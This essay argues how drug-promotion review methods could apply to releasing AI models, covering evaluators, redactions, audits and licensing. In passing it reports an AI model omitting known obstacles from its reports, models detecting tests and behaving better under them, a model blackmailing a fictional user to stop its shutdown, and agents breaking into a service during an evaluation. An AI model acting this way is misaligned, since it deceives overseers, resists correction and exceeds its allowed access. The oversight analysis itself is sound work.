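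In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This seems related to the dishonesty that contributed to GPT-6.1's failure, though it may have been much milder. Unless OpenAI publishes the pass mark and the scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved or the company had become less strict.

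OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. This is a problem even for independent reviewers, because a model may behave better in a test than with customers.

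## Which parts of drug-promotion review carry over to AI models

Drug companies and AI developers both lose money while they wait for a reviewer's decision, and much of the harm from a bad approval falls on people outside the company. But reviewers of drug promotion assess material about a medicine that a regulator has already approved, while reviewers of an AI model assess the product itself, which no US regulator has to approve before release.

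People who propose ways to review AI models have borrowed mainly from internal audit, bank supervision and drug approval, and have given promotional review little attention. The conclusions below are therefore inferences from the drug rules and cases, not lessons AI researchers have drawn.

| Part of promotional review | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed final form | Partly | A developer can freeze a model but can't list everything it will do |
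| Reference text | Weakly | The developer writes the text |
| Separate kinds of expertise | Yes | Different faults need different specialists |
| Named certifier | Partly | AI has no professional register |
| Bar on authors certifying | Yes | The team that trained a model wants to see it launched |
| Pay unconnected to launch | Yes, with difficulty | Reviewers may own shares in the company |
| Recorded overruling | Yes | It costs almost nothing |
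| Re-review after a set time | Yes, but far sooner | Models and their uses change within weeks |
| Withdrawal | Only for models the developer hosts | Nobody can recall a downloaded copy |

### Fixing the final form

A UK signatory certifies a final version that nobody may change afterwards. An AI developer can similarly freeze a model, because its weights (the numbers set in training) are stored in a file, and a computer can check whether two copies match. But the model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, its tools and the filters around it. When OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, it changed only the instructions. Approval should therefore cover the whole configuration, and somebody outside the product team should decide whether a change to any part of it needs new tests.

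Even a frozen model is much harder to review than a leaflet. A reviewer can read all four pages about the heart tablet, but testers can only sample a model's answers and can easily miss rare faults. If a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that the fault occurs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean results. To be equally confident that it occurs in fewer than one in a million, they need about 3 million. If users had a billion conversations a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean 1,000 harmful ones.

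The situation is worse in practice, because the formula holds only if test conversations resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI has already found that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested.

Tests can also exaggerate a danger. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming (secret misbehaviour by a model) for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In one Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. The researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail, so the result is good evidence that the model could do this but poor evidence of how often customers would see it. A release reviewer needs both kinds of evidence and should not confuse them, just as a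 drug company may not imply that a result in animals has undemonstrated clinical significance.

### Reviewing what the developer claims

Developers also publish documents that a reviewer can read in full, such as system cards and risk reports. The methods of promotional review apply to these almost unchanged.

The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a staff survey, but METR thought the survey had little value as evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A medical reviewer would make the same objection to a leaflet that makes a stronger claim than its reference supports.

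The next report had a problem more like the one with the heart tablet's headline. The public version, issued in August, acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

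"Not yet by a factor of 2" is accurate if the figure is 1.97, but a reader could easily imagine 1.4. Anthropic had a reason for caution, since it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it could have published both the estimate and the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

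### A standard that the developer writes

A regulatory reviewer checks a leaflet against the drug's label. The closest equivalents to the label for a model's behaviour are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but both are weaker standards.

A brand team that dislikes a drug's label has to take evidence to the FDA, but an AI developer whose model fails the developer's own standard can rewrite the standard instead of changing the model. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed warning-sign tests included in the original promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had made the 2023 policy outdated. It had published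 a marked-up copy showing the change, although its main version history did not explicitly mention the change.

That promise concerned dangerous capabilities, but a company could revise a behaviour document just as easily. Standards do need revising, so a good rule would allow changes. It would set which version applies before testing starts and require somebody outside the launch team to approve any later change, with a published reason.

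The documents are also becoming less specific. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) groups the company's guidance under five values, including honesty and care, and drops much of the detailed style advice. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Both companies want models to use judgement in unforeseen situations. This approach may well produce better behaviour, but it makes breaches harder to prove. A reviewer can show that a photograph depicts a patient outside the drug's label, but two honest reviewers may disagree about whether an answer showed enough care, as they might about "Live Lighter".

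A label also records what a regulator accepted from the trials, while a behaviour document describes the developer's aims, so reviewers have to turn the document into tests. "Respect the user's wishes" might become "asks permission before sending data to an outside service", with a pass mark that somebody sets before seeing the results. Without a test, even a clear rule may not stop a launch, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

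### The people who review and sign

Using reviewers with different expertise carries over easily to AI models. A biologist can judge whether a model would help somebody grow a virus, but may not notice that it encourages lonely users to depend on it. Each kind of fault needs a named person responsible for checking it, or reviewers will assume that a colleague has done so, as they sometimes do on drug committees.

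Barring authors from certifying their own work is also simple. The team that trained a model can explain it to the reviewers without approving it. The rule should also cover automated graders, because a model built from much the same data as the one under test may miss the same errors.

The named certifier is harder to carry over to AI, because UK signatories are accountable through a professional register and AI testers have no such register. Anthropic does have a named responsible scaling officer. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the post is now held by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, who presumably owns a large stake in the company and so would have a financial interest in its releases.

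Naming a certifier is still worthwhile. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update does not identify who overrode the uneasy testers, and a signed certificate would have. The certificate should list what the testers examined and what they could not settle, because nobody can honestly certify that a model will always behave well. One person cannot check all of this, so the certifier would have to delegate, as Germany's information officer does. But major models come out far less often than leaflets, so the certifier would have time to study each one.

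Certification would matter most if a model stayed unreleased until the certifier signed, which would be the veto that OpenAI's advisory group lacks.

Pay is the hardest part to carry over. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Applying the same rule inside the company would exclude any tester paid partly in shares. Suppose a tester owns 0.001% of a developer, and delaying a model lowers the developer's value by $5 billion. The delay costs the tester $50,000, whereas the invented reviewer of the heart tablet risked losing a $2,000 bonus. Owning shares also encourages some caution, because they fall if a release goes badly, but their price may barely reflect harm to people who are not customers. A developer could pay new reviewers in cash and let existing ones sell their shares. At least, it could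 keep launch dates out of reviewers' bonus targets and have somebody outside the product team write their appraisals.

Recording when a reviewer is overruled requires no new science. If the chief executive rejects a reviewer's advice, both sign a note giving their reasons, and the board receives it before the launch. The developer can keep technical details confidential to protect trade secrets and still publish that a reviewer objected.

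### Reviewing again, and withdrawing

The UK's two-year limit on a certificate would be far too long for an AI model. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the situation as of 15 July, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* suggests that even this one-month gap is long. Scheduled reviews, perhaps every three months, are useful as a backstop, but most reviews should follow an event, such as new tools, new training or a serious incident.

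It is hard to decide which changes to a model are large enough to need a new review. An Illinois law will require developers, from 2027, to publish a report before deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed how the model treated people, though it could have looked like routine maintenance. A developer should judge the size of a change by its effect on the model's behaviour, and so should run some tests before calling the change small.

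Withdrawal works better for a hosted model than for a leaflet. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, while a drug company may never recover every copy of a leaflet from its representatives. But a developer that lets people download a model's weights cannot get them back, so review before release has to be stricter. Managers can also use easy withdrawal as an excuse to launch first and watch what happens.

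Unlike a draft leaflet under review, a model can do damage before its release. For this reason, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public deployment was not enough. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Some of the review therefore has to happen before staff use a model or give it internet access, and promotional review offers no guidance on this.

### Who chooses, pays and informs the assessor

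METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test of outside review, although it assessed the speed of research and not whether to release a model. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

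Anthropic invited METR to do the work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August risk report. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from the companies it assesses. It reported raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But AI companies do give METR the access and tokens (units of model use) it needs for its research, and an assessor that takes no fee can still worry about losing future access.

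Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR still got far more than outsiders usually do, but it had no equivalent of the engineers in Gujarat who turned up unannounced and repeated the auditors' readings.

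METR then sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted, and state whether its findings depended on that material. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the danger. The argument is reasonable, but it also suited a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell which motive decided each redaction. Somebody with no stake in Anthropic could read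 the full version and decide what to withhold. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand to see it.

Heavy redaction can be avoided. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where METR noted otherwise. That report was about AI agents escaping control inside the companies, so it probably required fewer secrets about how to train a better model.

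METR's independence allowed it to tell the public that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic did not stop it, even though the timing was awkward for the company. But METR's ability to do this depended on terms that another assessor might not get.

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express). Anthropic objected that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval over full reports. Later that month, Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as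 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fails on the most important point, because a bank does not choose its inspectors.

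Faculty, another of the company's evaluators, has more obvious commercial interests. It belongs to Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluators. Faculty may do excellent technical work, but Accenture would have reasons to stay on good terms with a major AI supplier even if the evaluation paid nothing.

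Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes a partial remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can disagree with them and companies find it harder to get away with "overly-friendly evaluators". METR's own November report fell short of that standard, as METR acknowledged.

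Rivals could also do some of the checking. Rival drug companies brought more than half of the UK's off-label promotion cases, so competitors can be useful critics. OpenAI says that it and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. But the models were already public, and companies that expect to test each other again may soften their criticism.

### The Illinois audits

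Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

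Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their procedures work. That is better than a policy that nobody checks. But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer hires the auditor. Industrial plants in Gujarat also hired their own pollution auditors, who passed most of the plants that were breaking the limits.

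AI audits might go better, since Illinois has rules on what auditors may see and what becomes public, and reporters will read the results. But the auditors' incentive is the same, and the remedy that worked in Gujarat would be fairly easy to copy. The state could charge developers a fixed fee, assign auditors at random and pay somebody else to recheck part of their work. But random assignment needs a pool of competent auditors, and few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Illinois might have to start by approving each developer's choice of auditor.

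The audits also happen only once a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of each other, so an annual auditor will mostly examine decisions the company has already carried out. The auditor's role resembles that of the outside organisation that checks QOL's systems without approving each email. Much of the audit will presumably cover the developer's own safety framework. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, including internal governance and outside evaluation, but leaves the developer considerable freedom over how strict to be.

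### Internal audit

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a check inside the company but outside the release process. It follows the Three Lines Model, the Institute of Internal Auditors' scheme for dividing responsibility for risk. At an AI developer, the first line would be the people who build and launch models. The second would be safety and compliance staff, who advise and challenge them. The third would be internal audit, which tells the board whether the first two are doing their jobs.

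In drug promotion, the brand team would be the first line and the review committee the second, though Schuett does not make this comparison. An internal auditor would pull fifty approved leaflets from the archive, check whether the references supported the claims, and count how often an executive had overruled a reviewer. Approving the heart-tablet leaflet would not be the auditor's job. At an AI company, the auditor could ask who set the pass marks, whether anyone changed them after seeing the results, and what happened to testers who objected.

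Because an internal auditor reports to the board, the audit can cover even the chief executive's own decisions. Schuett admits that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individuals who can recognise a bad practice. Capture seems the most serious of these, because if the board relies on the chief executive to choose, pay and brief the auditor, the auditor is no more independent than any other employee.

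*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices, including how much technical information auditors should see, how often they should report, and whether they should be employees or outsiders. Outsiders are more independent, but each one adds to the risk of leaked secrets. An employee can read all the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public but normally cannot publish a finding against the company's wishes, while METR can publish a finding but cannot show the evidence. A developer could use both an internal auditor and an outside assessor, and have the auditor confirm to the board that the assessor received everything relevant.

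### FDA-style approval

None of these arrangements requires anyone outside the company to agree to a release, but an FDA for AI would. It would also provide something like the missing label, because a regulator would decide what the evidence supports and the developer could not change that decision before a launch.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They looked at approval regulation, in which a company must run certain experiments and a government licence depends at least partly on the results. They found several reasons why a simple copy would fit AI badly:

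- **The product is hard to define.** A regulator could license the underlying model, the chatbot built on it, or each customer's modified version.
- **Nobody knows the range of possible harms.** A drug trial can count heart attacks, but there may be no sensible way to put a probability on an unfamiliar disaster.
- **Harm can spread.** A drug mostly affects the person who takes it, while a model's mistakes or misuse can reach people who never touched it.
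- **Many parties are involved.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third connect it to a hospital's records.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods, which could remove some of these obstacles.

Later developments help with some of Carpenter and Ezell's objections. The Illinois law defines which developers and models it covers by revenue and computing power, though a small model can be dangerous and the meaning of "substantially modified" is open to dispute. Uncertainty about harm remains the harder problem. Cotra, writing about safety standards in general and not in reply to them, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. A licence granted on such claims might reassure people more than it should. METR's point about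 danger before deployment is a further objection, since a regulator that waited for an application to release a model could act months too late.

Requiring approval before release can push companies to produce the evidence that approval depends on. Drug companies run large trials partly because the FDA will not license a medicine without them, and AI developers might improve their tests quickly if a release depended on it. Waiting to require approval until the tests are good enough could take a long time. However, a regulator that is independent of sales can still fail, as France's did with the drug Mediator, and a slow regulator would keep useful models from people who need them.

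The drug cases suggest starting with oversight that stops short of full licensing. A regulator could choose each developer's assessor and approve a short list of firm rules, along with the tests for them. One such rule might require a model to ask permission before going beyond its authorised task. The developer would still control the rest of its behaviour document and decide when to release, but it could no longer lower the pass mark for those tests just before a launch.
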